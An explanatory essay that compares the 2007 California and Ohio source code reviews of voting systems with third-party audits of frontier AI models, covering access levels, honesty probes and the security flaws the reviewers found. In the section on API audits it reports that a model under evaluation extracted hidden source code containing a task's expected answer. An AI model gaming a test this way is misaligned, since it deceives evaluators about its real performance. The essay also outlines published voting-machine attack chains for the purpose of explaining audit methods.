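# What reviews of voting system source code teach about third-party audits of AI models

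## How voting systems are certified and how AI models are audited

A voting system is all the equipment and software that defines ballots, records votes and counts them, from the polling place to the county office. In the United States, private companies build these systems, private laboratories test them against a written federal standard, and state officials decide which ones their counties may use. Starting in 2003, outside computer scientists examined systems that had already passed this process. They read the source code, tried to attack the machines, and found serious flaws in nearly every system they examined.

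Third-party auditing of artificial intelligence (AI) models is at an earlier stage. In a third-party audit, people who do not work for the company that built a model examine it and report on how it behaves or whether the company's safety claims hold up. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Such a pledge leaves open what the auditor can see, which standard applies, who pays and what the public learns. Election officials faced the same choices twenty years earlier, and detailed written records show how those choices turned out.

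### One vote, from ballot design to county total

The voting system that Election Systems & Software (ES&S) sold to Ohio and many other places is a convenient example because *Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System*, by Aviv, Cerný and colleagues, describes its parts. The paper followed a review that Ohio's Secretary of State commissioned in 2007. By the company's own count, ES&S had 97,000 touchscreen machines in 20 states and 30,000 optical ballot readers in 43.

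Before an election, county staff start by entering the districts, voters and candidates into the election management system, the software that prepares ballots and adds up results. ES&S's version, Unity, is a set of Windows programs that share files. Some lay out the ballot for paper and for the screen. Another copies the ballot definition, the data a machine needs to display or read the right ballot, onto portable memory devices. Touchscreen machines use a palm-sized cartridge that communicates by infrared light, polling-place scanners use a memory card, and the large scanner at the county office uses a Zip disk.

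If the voter's polling place has touchscreens, a poll worker inserts a cartridge into the machine and selects the correct ballot. The voter touches the names on the screen, and the machine writes the choices directly into its own memory. This is why its official name is a "direct recording electronic" machine, or DRE. A printer behind a plastic window also keeps a running paper log. When the polls close, a poll worker collects the vote totals on a cartridge, which goes back to the county.

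With paper ballots, the voter marks a sheet and feeds it into an optical scanner on top of a locked ballot box. The scanner reads the marks, updates the counts on its memory card and drops the sheet into the box, where it stays available for a hand recount. The big county scanner does the same for batches of ballots, often from several precincts at once.

On election night, county staff load the cartridges, cards and disks into the election management system, and one of its programs adds up the votes. Besides ballots and totals, the memory card for the polling-place scanner and the Zip disk for the county scanner can deliver new firmware, the program that runs inside the machine. The memory card travels in both directions between the county office and the polling place.

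### Who approves a voting system

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) now certifies voting systems for the federal government, but the approval process predates it. According to the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual* (2006), the Federal Election Commission adopted the first national standards for computer-based voting systems in January 1990, when no national body existed to test systems against them.

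The state election directors filled the gap through their own association, which is not a government agency. The House Committee on Science's *Testing and Certification for Voting Equipment* (2004) describes their scheme. The association approved a few private test laboratories. Wyle Laboratories examined hardware, and CIBER and SysTest examined software. Manufacturers sent their equipment to these laboratories and paid for the testing. If the equipment passed, the association put it on a list of "Qualified" systems. The states still decided what to buy. Some had made the federal standards compulsory, but few ran effective tests of their own on the machines they received. Georgia did so with Kennesaw State University and sent back five percent of its new machines for various defects.

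Congress reorganised this in October 2002 with the Help America Vote Act, which created the EAC. The act made the commission responsible for issuing the standards, now called the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, accrediting test laboratories on the advice of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and certifying the systems that pass. The EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) describes this as the first federal provision for testing and certifying voting systems nationwide. (VSTL stands for "voting system test laboratory"; such firms were previously called ITAs, or "independent testing authorities".) But the first commissioners took office only at the end of 2003, and according to the House committee, the testing regime in June 2004 was essentially the one that had existed before the act.

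Federal law does not require states to buy certified equipment, but many states have written the federal programme into their own laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*, this gives the voluntary guidelines considerable influence in practice. A system today therefore normally goes from the vendor to a test laboratory, then to the EAC, and then to a state, which may add its own conditions.

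### Certification tests, red teams and source code reviews

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a trained person can read. Another program translates it into the instructions that a machine runs, which are very hard for a person to follow. A county that buys a voting machine needs only the translated version, so a vendor can sell thousands of machines without letting a customer read the source code.

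In certification testing, the tester checks whether the system meets each requirement in the standard and records the result. The Congressional Research Service (2024) says the EAC's programme is designed primarily for this purpose, and contrasts it with penetration testing, in which testers simulate attacks. The EAC has since added some penetration testing to the preliminary review in which a laboratory decides whether a system is ready for the main tests.

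Testers who attack a system in this way form a red team. They start with something an attacker might want, such as a false vote total, and look for any way to get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) stresses how such testers chain together weaknesses that look minor individually. The paper also points out that an easy break-in shows the defences are poor, while a failed attempt shows much less, since a foreign government with more time and money might still succeed.

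A source code review means reading a program's code to look for flaws. A reader can find flaws that no tester has happened to trigger, such as a password check that one unusual input skips, but reading takes a long time. Aviv and colleagues had seven people and ten weeks to review nearly 670,000 lines of code in twelve programming languages, or more than 9,000 lines per person per week. They started with the parts where they expected trouble (random number generation, cryptography, memory management and the code that handles outside input) and did not try to read everything. Their findings are therefore a sample, and modules that nobody opened may have other flaws.

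These methods work well together. The Ohio team had both the machines and the code, so its members could test on the machines what they had read in the code. At the same time, the security company MicroSolved worked with SysTest Labs to examine the ES&S system without the source code, and also found many vulnerabilities.

### What a frontier model consists of

"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are in effect very long calculations with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. During training, the developer's software changes the weights a little at a time until the model becomes good at continuing text and then at following instructions. The weights determine what the model does, but nobody wrote them, and they can't be read like source code.

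When a customer types a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights in one layer of calculation after another. The intermediate results are the activations, and they are different for every input. At the end comes a raw score, or logit, for each token that could follow. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

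*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only three candidates and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next. A customer normally sees the token that came out and not the runners-up. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate reasoning, before the answer, and a company can hide that text or show only part of it.

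Customers rarely use the model by itself. The company places a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of whatever the customer types. As safeguards, it trains the model to refuse certain requests and may also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. Customers reach the model through an interface, either a chat window or an application programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests to the company's computers. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on those computers.

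### Black-box, API and weight-level audits

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer does. If the model refuses to help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the auditor may not be able to tell why. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. The system prompt may also forbid the subject, or a classifier may have blocked the answer.

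In an API audit, the auditor still works through an interface, but the developer provides more access than customers get. This can include word probabilities, hidden reasoning, a version without safeguards, or fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the auditor supplies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI gave it the final model, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests the safeguards were off. METR gave the model software tasks and could examine how it reached its results. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

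In a weight-level audit, the auditor can run the model and inspect its weights and activations. To build a probe, for example, the auditor records activations while the model produces true and false statements, then fits a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, it provides some evidence about the model's honesty that does not depend on the wording of its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists internal signs of "lying" and "honesty" among the things such access could reveal. The auditor can work on site or through a special interface to the developer's servers, so the developer need not hand over a copy of the weights. Even so, Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators of closed models rarely, if ever, got to see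 model internals. Access is easier for open-weight models, which anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several past evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement.

An auditor may also have records access: training data, logs, internal documents and conversations with staff. This can accompany any of the three levels, and it can matter more than access to the model if the question is about the company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a METR team spent eleven weeks studying how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The team drew on internal performance data, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models. Some auditors now go further and work inside a company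 for a period, as embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people to spend four months within OpenAI, under agreed limits on what they may see.

The terms for describing auditors' access to AI models are unsettled. Brundage and colleagues divide access into black-box, gray-box, white-box and "outside-the-box", which covers materials and privileges beyond the running system. Charnock and colleagues also use black, grey and white, but they set different boundaries between the categories and treat information about the model separately.

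| What the auditor gets | Kind of access | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, as a customer sees them | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Raw chain of thought | API | Black-box | Gray-box |
| A version without safety training | API | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Word probabilities | API | Grey-box | Gray-box |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | API | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
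| Full activations | Weight-level | White-box | White-box |
| Training data and internal reports | Records | Model information | Outside-the-box |

The two schemes differ enough to mislead readers. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol would count as black-box in one and as a mixture of gray-box and outside-the-box in the other. Writers also define "audit" more or less strictly. Brundage and colleagues are among the stricter ones, reserving "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information, which would exclude a purely black-box audit.

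### Why compare the two

Voting systems and frontier AI models are both proprietary products that the public depends on, and in both cases the maker controls most of what outsiders see. In 2004 anyone could find out that a voting machine had passed its laboratory tests, but the House Committee on Science noted that the complete results were unavailable because they counted as proprietary information. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

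There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information that malicious actors could use, along with commercially sensitive details of computing power and training. But voters and customers cannot check whether a particular secret is kept for such reasons. They have to rely on the few people who get a closer look, and on the terms of access those people could get.

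## What the independent reviews of voting systems found

Diebold's touchscreen voting machines had a significant share of the American market when the source code for one of them leaked. Four computer scientists studied the code in 2003. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) reported that it fell far below even the most minimal security standards in other fields. The programmers had used cryptography incorrectly, and a voter with no inside help could cast any number of votes without the system detecting it. Poll workers could alter votes and match them to voters. The paper concluded that the machine was unsuitable for a general election, and that any paperless system might have similar flaws, whatever certification it held.

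The four researchers had only a leaked program to study. Maryland, Ohio, California and Florida later commissioned their own studies, all of which found vulnerabilities. But Aviv and colleagues point out that almost all of these studies examined only one machine or one part of a system. In 2007 California, and then Ohio, asked outside researchers to examine complete systems.

### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

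Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State and chief election official, contracted with the University of California to examine voting systems from three vendors: Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. California had already certified all three systems. According to the Secretary of State's office, each system had its own source code team, red team and document team, and another group studied access for voters with disabilities and voters who need languages other than English. The document reviewers could read the test laboratories' reports and the results of the state's certification tests.

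According to *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007), the reviewers started on 31 May, received the code on 7 June and delivered their report on 20 July. Eight people therefore had about six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines, or some 16,000 lines per person per week. Like the ES&S reviewers in Ohio, they concentrated on the code most likely to affect security and reliability, and they warned that this approach was particularly unlikely to uncover a back door that a malicious programmer had hidden. Their report is therefore good evidence of poor design and careless programming, but weak evidence about whether anyone sabotaged the code.

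The source code team that reviewed Diebold's system concluded that the software's controls could not guarantee a trustworthy election. Rubin (2007), in *California source code study results*, quotes the team's finding that "serious design flaws" had led directly to vulnerabilities that attackers could use to affect election outcomes. Rubin, one of the four people who had studied the leaked Diebold code, thought the new reports should end the use of these machines in public elections. The team also judged, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007), that one skilled person with temporary access to one machine could plausibly carry out an attack. Malicious code could then spread to every voting machine in the polling places and to the county's servers.

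Hart's system depends heavily on connections between its parts. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) found that Hart had mostly designed each component to trust any other component, or anything that looked like one. A voter could connect to an unsecured link in the polling place, take over eSlates (Hart's electronic voting machines) and add votes. A poll worker could use the management connections to replace a machine's software. The team stressed that Hart had built these functions in on purpose and that they were not bugs, but an attacker could use them in ways Hart had never intended.

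The Hart team also found that an attacker who took over one polling-place device could go on to alter every other device in the county. The attack would go through a program at the county office that backs up the devices and verifies that they are correct. This program did not properly check the data that the devices sent, so an attacker could use one device to take it over. The team tested some parts of this attack but ran out of time before trying the whole sequence. It also found that anyone with the raw ballot records could reconstruct the order of the votes and, with a list of the order in which people voted, work out how each person had voted.

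Blaze and colleagues found that none of the Sequoia system's software mechanisms for sending results or updating programs was reliably protected against tampering. In every case they examined, an attacker could easily get around the cryptography. Sequoia had written nearly all the secret keys permanently into its products, and they were apparently identical in all the equipment it shipped. Someone who got hold of a Sequoia machine in another state could therefore extract the keys that protected elections in every California county that used the system.

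The red teams reached similar conclusions by attacking the equipment. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) reports that they showed how to compromise the technology and security of all three systems. They were instructed to make no assumptions about locks, seals or procedures that a county might use to compensate for weak software. The dispute about the results centred on that condition.

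### Ohio's EVEREST study

Ohio's review, EVEREST, followed a few months later. It covered Hart, ES&S and Premier Election Solutions, which was Diebold's new name. ES&S was the important addition, because California's main review had not examined its products. *Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007), written by the Secretary of State who commissioned the study, cites falling public trust, documented malfunctions and the flaws that other states had found.

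Testing ran from 5 October to 7 December 2007. A team from Pennsylvania State University examined the Premier and Hart systems, and a University of Pennsylvania team read the ES&S code. A third group, with members from Santa Barbara, focused on attacking the ES&S equipment. Two companies worked in parallel, one of them without access to the source code. All three vendors sent staff to train the testers, supplied code and documents, and answered technical questions. Several counties lent equipment that they used in real elections.

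*EVEREST* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007), the full academic report, lists each flaw separately, so counting the entries gives an idea of the scale.

| System | Source code | Earlier flaws confirmed | New flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier | over 330,000 lines | 49 | 48 |
| Hart | over 360,000 lines | 36 | 27 |
| ES&S | nearly 670,000 lines | not listed separately | 44 in all |

The Penn State team thus doubled the number of publicly known vulnerabilities in the Premier system in about nine weeks. The entries vary a good deal in importance. One records that the key to a Premier ballot box also opens a Hart ballot box, while another describes how a voter could cast an unlimited number of votes without special tools. The totals are also a poor basis for ranking the vendors, because the teams spent different amounts of time on each system and had different earlier studies to build on.

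In *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*, Butler, Enck and colleagues explain how the Penn State team worked. The team members first attended day-long training sessions run by the vendors and read the earlier studies. They then tried to confirm the flaws that others had reported, which gave the public a second opinion and taught the team how the systems worked and where similar mistakes might be. After that, they concentrated on finding new flaws, especially in equipment that nobody had reviewed.

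When a team member identified a possible weakness, they analysed the code in detail or carried out the attack on a machine. They then wrote a description precise enough for someone else to repeat the work, with file names, line numbers and code samples. The flaw went into the report only if a colleague who had played no part in the discovery confirmed it. This rule made false alarms less likely, which mattered because the team's automated code scanner produced far more warnings than the team could check.

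The procedure could do nothing about flaws that nobody noticed, and there were probably many. Butler and colleagues say that the reviewers were still finding flaws at an increasing rate when the study ended. If they had been close to finding everything, new flaws should have become harder to find. Part of the increase may reflect the reviewers' growing familiarity with the code, but even then the list was far from complete.

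### Flaws that kept recurring

California and Ohio between them examined products from four competing vendors. The details differed, but the same kinds of mistake appeared again and again.

The reviews found that systems from ES&S, Premier and Hart did not adequately protect election data. Many people handle the memory cards and cartridges that carry votes to the county office. Software can protect the data by attaching a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate, so that an altered vote no longer matches its code. ES&S used no cryptography for its polling-place scanner. It encrypted data for its touchscreen machines, but stored enough information on the same cartridge for an attacker to recover the key. Premier's device for loading many memory cards at once calculated its key from a serial number, which was 0 on every unit. With Hart's system, someone could copy a memory card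 during the day and later write the old copy back, erasing all the votes recorded in between. The county would probably not notice unless it held a recount.

Several machines also accepted new software without checking where it came from. Premier's electronic poll book, which poll workers used to look up voters, searched any memory card for a new operating system when it started and accepted a file with the right name. The Penn State team wrote its own program for another Premier device, which prepared the smart cards that voters inserted into touchscreen machines, and loaded it through an ordinary cable. ES&S's polling-place scanner installed new firmware from a memory card after a brief message on the screen, without requiring a password.

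Defences against insiders were particularly poor. The Penn State researchers needed only a screwdriver and about two minutes to replace the card that holds a Hart scanner's program. They broke three seals, so a careful official might have noticed afterwards. Finding out how someone voted would leave less evidence. When the team fed ten numbered ballots through the scanner, the ballots fell into the box in order, so a poll worker who remembered when a certain person voted could help a colleague at the county office find that person's ballot.

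An attacker could also change the logs that officials would consult if they suspected an attack. One of Hart's county programs lets an operator adjust vote totals by hand and records the adjustment, but the team could delete that record or relabel it as something harmless. On Premier's card-loading computer, the team erased whole log files, and the software started new ones without raising an alarm. Premier's touchscreen machines also keep a paper record, and the team showed that a household chemical, injected through a gap in the printer's housing, made it unreadable without disturbing a seal.

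Finally, the reviewers found functions that the vendors had not documented. ES&S touchscreen machines recognised a quality-assurance cartridge that bypassed every password, and Aviv and colleagues found no mention of it in the manuals or training materials they had received. Hart's ballot-printing program had a hidden menu for producing ballots that were already filled in. The eSlate, Hart's electronic voting machine, also accepted simulated button presses and wheel turns from an outside computer. The Penn State team used this function to write a program that voted by itself, casting a vote every 20 to 30 seconds. The program had about 200 lines of code and took a little over two hours to write. The county software counted these votes as usual, and the logs contained no sign of anything wrong.

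Some of these problems are small programming errors that a vendor could correct one at a time. Missing authentication is harder to fix because the machines, the memory cards and the county software all have to change together. Butler and colleagues therefore concluded that the safest course was to redesign the Premier and Hart systems.

### How one machine could infect a county

The ES&S system is the clearest example of how separate flaws can combine. Aviv and colleagues describe an attack that starts with one voter at one touchscreen machine and ends with altered software throughout the county. It relies on a buffer overflow, a common programming error in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but does not check the data's length. Any excess overwrites neighbouring memory, so an attacker can craft data that make the computer run instructions hidden in them.

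1. The voter uses the slot on the front of the touchscreen machine that normally holds the poll worker's cartridge. The machine's software has a buffer overflow in the code that reads cartridges, so data from a fake one can take control of the machine and change its firmware.
2. When the polls close, the machine writes its results onto a cartridge as usual. The altered firmware adds data designed to attack the county office's software.
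3. County staff load the cartridge to count the votes. The election management system has a buffer overflow of its own in the code that reads results. The attacker's program takes control of the computer that adds up the votes for the whole county.
4. Before the next election, that same computer prepares the memory devices for the polling places. It can now put altered firmware on them, and the touchscreen machines and polling-place scanners will install it.

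After step 3, the attacker can already change the county's totals in the current election. Step 4 lets the attack continue into later elections, because every major part of the system then runs the attacker's software. The voter never needs to enter the county office, and the staff there do nothing unusual. Once the infection had reached the county computer, replacing the first machine would not stop the attack.

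Each step depends on one component accepting data from another without adequately checking it. Securing the county office does not prevent this, because staff must load data from polling places to count votes. The county also could not easily detect the change afterwards, because ES&S provided no reliable tool for extracting a machine's firmware and comparing it with the approved version. The machine checked its own firmware, but malicious firmware could omit that check.

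McDaniel and colleagues list an infection of the entire election process among the attack scenarios that succeeded. The California team had tested only parts of a comparable attack on the Hart system.

Paper ballots limit the damage, because officials can recount them by hand if an infected scanner reports false totals. Touchscreen machines offer less protection, because their firmware also controls the printer behind the plastic window. Infected firmware could print a wrong choice, which the voter might not check, or cancel the printed ballot after the voter leaves and print a replacement.

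### The objection about election procedures

The vendors mainly objected that these attacks took place in laboratories and ignored how counties run elections. Real polling places have locks, seals and other people watching. An attacker there has a few minutes with a machine, while the researchers had weeks, manuals and expert help.

The objection is partly valid for the California red teams, which deliberately did not consider such safeguards. The source code reviewers acknowledged a similar limit. Blaze and colleagues did not examine county procedures and wrote that the practical danger depended heavily on them. Inguva and colleagues noted that a manual check of the paper trail would catch some of the attacks on the Hart system, and declined to say whether California should keep using it.

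Even so, security depended heavily on the procedures. Blaze and colleagues thought Sequoia's locks, seals and handling rules appeared to rest on the belief that the software was much more secure than it was. A seal can at best reveal that someone has opened a machine. Aviv and colleagues point out that if officials keep using a machine with a broken seal on election day, they may count fraudulent votes, but if they set it aside, they may lose genuine votes already cast. An attacker could therefore destroy votes just by breaking the seal.

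The Florida Department of State's *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software*, another review from 2007, also describes an attack that officials could not undo even if they discovered it. The malicious ballots would look essentially the same as genuine ones, so nobody could remove them from the count.

Blaze (2007), who led the Sequoia source code team, argued that the source code reports answered many of the complaints about the red teams' work by showing why the attacks succeeded. The causes lay deep in all three vendors' software. A related complaint was that real attackers would lack the reviewers' inside information. A commenter on Schneier (2007), *California Voting Machine Audit Results*, who had worked for a security software company, replied that anyone in its IT department could get the source code, so a determined adversary would only need to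 get someone hired by a vendor. This is one person's experience, but Diebold's code had already leaked without such effort.

In Ohio's study, the Penn State team tried its attacks on actual machines, partly to answer the objection that its work lacked real-world conditions. Many attacks needed no more access than a poll worker or voter normally has. For example, Aviv and colleagues found that someone could misalign a touchscreen in about a minute so that it would not register touches for a certain candidate. From a distance, misaligning the screen looked much like ordinary voting. They add that several places had reported screens behaving this way during real elections. Such reports do not prove an attack, since a screen can also lose its alignment by accident.

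Brunner also had election officials from twelve counties, split equally between the two major parties, assess the findings against their own experience. MicroSolved, the company that attacked the systems without source code, also reviewed the state's safeguards. It concluded that Ohio's election officials had not established clear and effective security policies, and that many county boards lacked the staff and money to find solutions themselves. So, at least in Ohio, no one could safely assume that good procedures made up for bad software.

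These findings do not show that anyone had used the flaws to change an election. The reviewers showed what an attacker could do, but they did not estimate how likely an attack was.

### What California did, and whether the vendors fixed the flaws

The law required Bowen to decide by 3 August 2007 whether the reviewed systems could stay in use the following year. The public hearing was on 30 July, and the source code reports became public only on 2 August. Bowen withdrew approval of the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems and, in the same decision, granted it again with conditions. The conditions tightened security and restricted how counties could use the equipment. The state also issued rules for counting some ballots by hand after an election. Bowen's office revised the conditions several times, most recently for Sequoia in October 2009.

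ES&S had not been part of the main review, and on 3 August Bowen rescinded its approval without reapproving it on conditions. Its InkaVote Plus system then went through a source code review and red team testing, with reports in October and a public hearing in November. The state approved it conditionally on 2 January 2008. ES&S therefore had to wait five months, while vendors whose systems had done badly in the main review could continue under restrictions. This gave vendors a good reason to cooperate, even if they expected an unflattering report.

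Other dealings with ES&S went slowly. On a call in September 2007, a state official told CACEO, the association of California's county election officials, that the company had combined two systems in one application. State staff had spent a couple of months trying to find out which one it wanted tested. The call also shows that the review had influenced ordinary approvals, since a new Diebold system for Los Angeles County was already undergoing red team testing and a source code review. The state later held a hearing on another ES&S product, the AutoMARK A200. The California Secretary of State's *ES&S AutoMARK Information* lists a complaint for civil penalties, damages and restitution in that case.

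California's conditions mainly changed how people handled the machines. The flaws in the software took longer to fix. When the Penn State team checked the Premier and Hart systems in Ohio that autumn, it confirmed 85 flaws that earlier studies had reported. The California reports were only a few months old, which left little time to correct a large system and get it reapproved, so it would be unfair to judge the vendors on this figure alone.

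Other weaknesses had lasted longer. Some of those that Blaze and colleagues found in Sequoia's system appeared to match those in an October 2006 report for Alameda County. In May 2006 the security researcher Harri Hursti had reported that a Diebold touchscreen machine would install an operating system from a memory card without checking where it came from. The Ohio team, which included Hursti, found that the machine still did so at the end of 2007. Premier's newer electronic poll book had the same flaw, which suggests that the company had repeated the mistake.

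Because of earlier security studies, Ohio had also required Premier to install Digital Guardian, another company's program meant to stop anyone from tampering with the county's election computer. The Penn State team found eleven problems with it. The ordinary account for running elections had full administrator rights, which made the protection much easier to disable. Digital Guardian also blocked a list of programs, but the researchers could run some of them by copying them to a different folder.

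## What access the reviewers had, and what each kind revealed

Ohio's 2007 review offers the best available comparison between examining a voting system with its source code and examining it without. University teams read the code of the Premier, Hart and ES&S systems and also attacked the machines. MicroSolved attacked the same three systems that autumn without seeing the code. The university teams and MicroSolved found many of the same flaws, but each also found some that the other didn't.

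A tester without source code can still learn a lot about a program. The machine contains a version translated for its processor, which a skilled person can copy and gradually work out, a process called reverse engineering. The tester can also open the case, plug in cables and feed the machine unusual data.

### Who had what in Ohio

MicroSolved's *Hart System Executive Summary Report* describes tests at a state facility, where the testers had unrestricted access to the machines. Hart gave them about as much training as poll workers get, and they otherwise relied on information already published by Hart or others. MicroSolved conceded that real attackers would not normally have such free access, but thought that determined ones could get it through bribery or a break-in.

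All the teams had working equipment. The main differences were in the code and the time:

| Team | System | Source code | Period in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSolved | Premier | No | 5–25 October |
| MicroSolved | ES&S | No | 5–16 November |
| MicroSolved | Hart | No | 20–30 November |
| Pennsylvania State University | Premier and Hart | Yes | 1 October–7 December |
| University of Pennsylvania | ES&S | Yes | 1 October–7 December |
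| WebWise Security (Santa Barbara) | ES&S | Yes | 1 October–7 December |

MicroSolved followed the same procedure for each system. It mapped every point where data entered or left, considered four kinds of attacker (from a curious voter to agents of a foreign state), and looked for places where a break-in could spread. Then it tested for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. It also graded each system on twelve basic security practices, such as using firewalls and encrypting important data. According to Brunner, ES&S passed one of the twelve, while Premier and Hart passed none.

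### What MicroSolved found without the code

MicroSolved had the most success against the computers at the county office, which ran ordinary versions of Windows and so were open to ordinary attack tools. Its *Hart System Technical Manager's Report* describes a network scan that found the same default account, with full administrator rights, on both of Hart's county computers. The testers soon got in with a password-guessing program. Because Hart had not encrypted the database of results, an attacker could then edit the votes.

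Premier's county computer had more protection, but little of it worked. MicroSolved's *Premier System Technical Details Report* notes that nobody had updated the anti-virus software since 2005. The testers shut down Digital Guardian, the protective program that Ohio had required, with a free tool from the Internet. Even when it was running, Digital Guardian often displayed a message that it had blocked an action and then allowed the action.

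Reviewers found other flaws by trying things on a machine. MicroSolved's *ES&S System Technical Details Report* records that anyone could close the polls on the polling-place scanner by pressing two buttons at once. A person who also knew the default password, which was public, could reopen the polls and reset the totals to zero. The scanner's memory card had a switch that stopped the machine from writing to it. If a poll worker moved the switch during voting, the scanner gave no warning and still printed a correct report at the end of the day, but the card was missing the votes cast while writing was blocked. Neither problem is among the nine that McDaniel and colleagues list for this scanner, although their teams had the code.

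MicroSolved also used fuzzing, in which a tester alters a program's input files, often at random, and watches what goes wrong. It altered the ballot files that Premier's card-loading device passes to the county software. With some of the altered files, the software showed the precinct as having reported but did not add its votes to the total. Neither program raised an alarm, so the county would have noticed only by comparing the paper tapes with the totals. The changes that caused this were more than 4,096 bytes into the file and mostly replaced zeros with another value. Beyond that, the testers could not predict which changes would work and did not know exactly why they did.

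Samples of output were enough to reveal how Hart's voting system generated voter access codes. Hart's controller, the console poll workers use to manage the voting machines, gives each voter a four-digit code. After collecting as few as 25 codes, MicroSolved worked out the formula and began predicting valid ones, which would let a person vote more than once. The serial numbers on Hart's paper ballots had the same weakness. The Penn State team, working from the source code, also reported that the voter codes were not random.

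### What it could only suspect

When MicroSolved's testers altered files on the memory card of an ES&S touchscreen machine, the software failed. Such a failure may be only a nuisance, or it may mean that an attacker can take over the machine with a buffer overflow. To tell which, a tester has to know what the program was doing with the data when it failed. MicroSolved wrote that this "could not be determined" in its testing, but rated the problem high risk because of its experience with other systems. Its suspicion about this kind of error was reasonable, since McDaniel and colleagues list three exploitable buffer overflows in the touchscreen machine's software.

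The difference is clearest in what the two teams did with a magnet. MicroSolved noticed that an ordinary magnet would switch on the ES&S touchscreen machine in place of the poll worker's cartridge. It rated the risk low because a voter could do little more than explore the menus. Aviv and colleagues used a magnet and a Palm handheld computer. They knew from their analysis how the cartridge and the machine communicate, so they could program the handheld to imitate a cartridge. With this equipment, a voter could delete all the votes and logs stored on the machine.

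The imitation cartridge could also act as ES&S's undocumented quality-assurance cartridge, which bypassed every password. That cartridge differs from a normal supervisor cartridge by a single character in the data exchanged with the machine. The source code handles this character as a separate case, so a reviewer reading the code can see it. A tester without the code would have to guess that such a character existed and then try the right one.

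MicroSolved's work on Hart shows how a favourable result can mislead. The testers judged the eSlate voting machine and its controller "quite resistant to physical attack", and could not get past their normal operating modes. They also thought Hart had hardened its software against buffer overflows. But the university report lists buffer overflows in one of Hart's county programs, which earlier reviewers had reported, and an open connection on the controller through which someone could erase votes and logs. The Penn State team also made the eSlate vote by itself. MicroSolved had accurately reported that it could not break in, but a county official could easily have read this as evidence that the machines were safe.

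Reviewers can find serious memory errors without source code, however. In Premier's card-loading software, MicroSolved found a buffer overflow that gave it control of the processor's instruction pointer, which determines what the processor does next. That is very strong evidence that an attacker could run their own program. MicroSolved may have done better with Premier's system partly because it had three weeks to test it and less than two for each of the others. Researchers had also been publishing findings about Premier's machines since 2003, and some of the file names MicroSolved needed for its attacks were already on the Internet.

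### What only the university teams found

According to Aviv and colleagues, the two commercial firms in the Ohio study reported a few problems that the university team had missed, but the university team alone found most of the far-reaching ones. The most important was an attack that spreads from one voter's touchscreen machine to the county office and then to every other machine. Finding it requires understanding how several programs handle each other's data, and MicroSolved, one of the commercial firms, could not tamper with the signals the ES&S components exchanged.

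Aviv and colleagues add that MicroSolved was unaware that an attacker could reach the county software through the other components. This seems a little unfair, because the company reported that several of the county programs failed to check the files they read, which an attacker might exploit to run malicious software. According to Brunner's summary, the company was also concerned that malicious code could travel from a touchscreen machine's memory card to the county server. MicroSolved had the general idea of the attack but could not show that it worked.

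The difference affected what officials could do next. Many of MicroSolved's findings came with a remedy that a county or vendor could apply fairly quickly, such as removing a default account or replacing a lock. The universities concluded that the vendors had to redesign their systems. Three county election officials rated MicroSolved's reports between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. Another group of three called some of the university report's language "over-hyped" and complained that the part on ES&S lacked solutions. Their reaction suggests that officials also need practical reports like MicroSolved's, though it does not make the universities' findings less accurate.

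### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

The teams differed in several ways besides access to source code. MicroSolved spent 11 to 21 days on each system, one after another. The universities had about nine weeks, and two teams worked only on ES&S.

The university teams also had unusually relevant experience. All eight members of the WebWise team had written the red team report on Sequoia's system for California a few months earlier. Two members of the University of Pennsylvania team had helped review Sequoia's source code. Having recently seen how a competing product failed must have helped them decide where to look.

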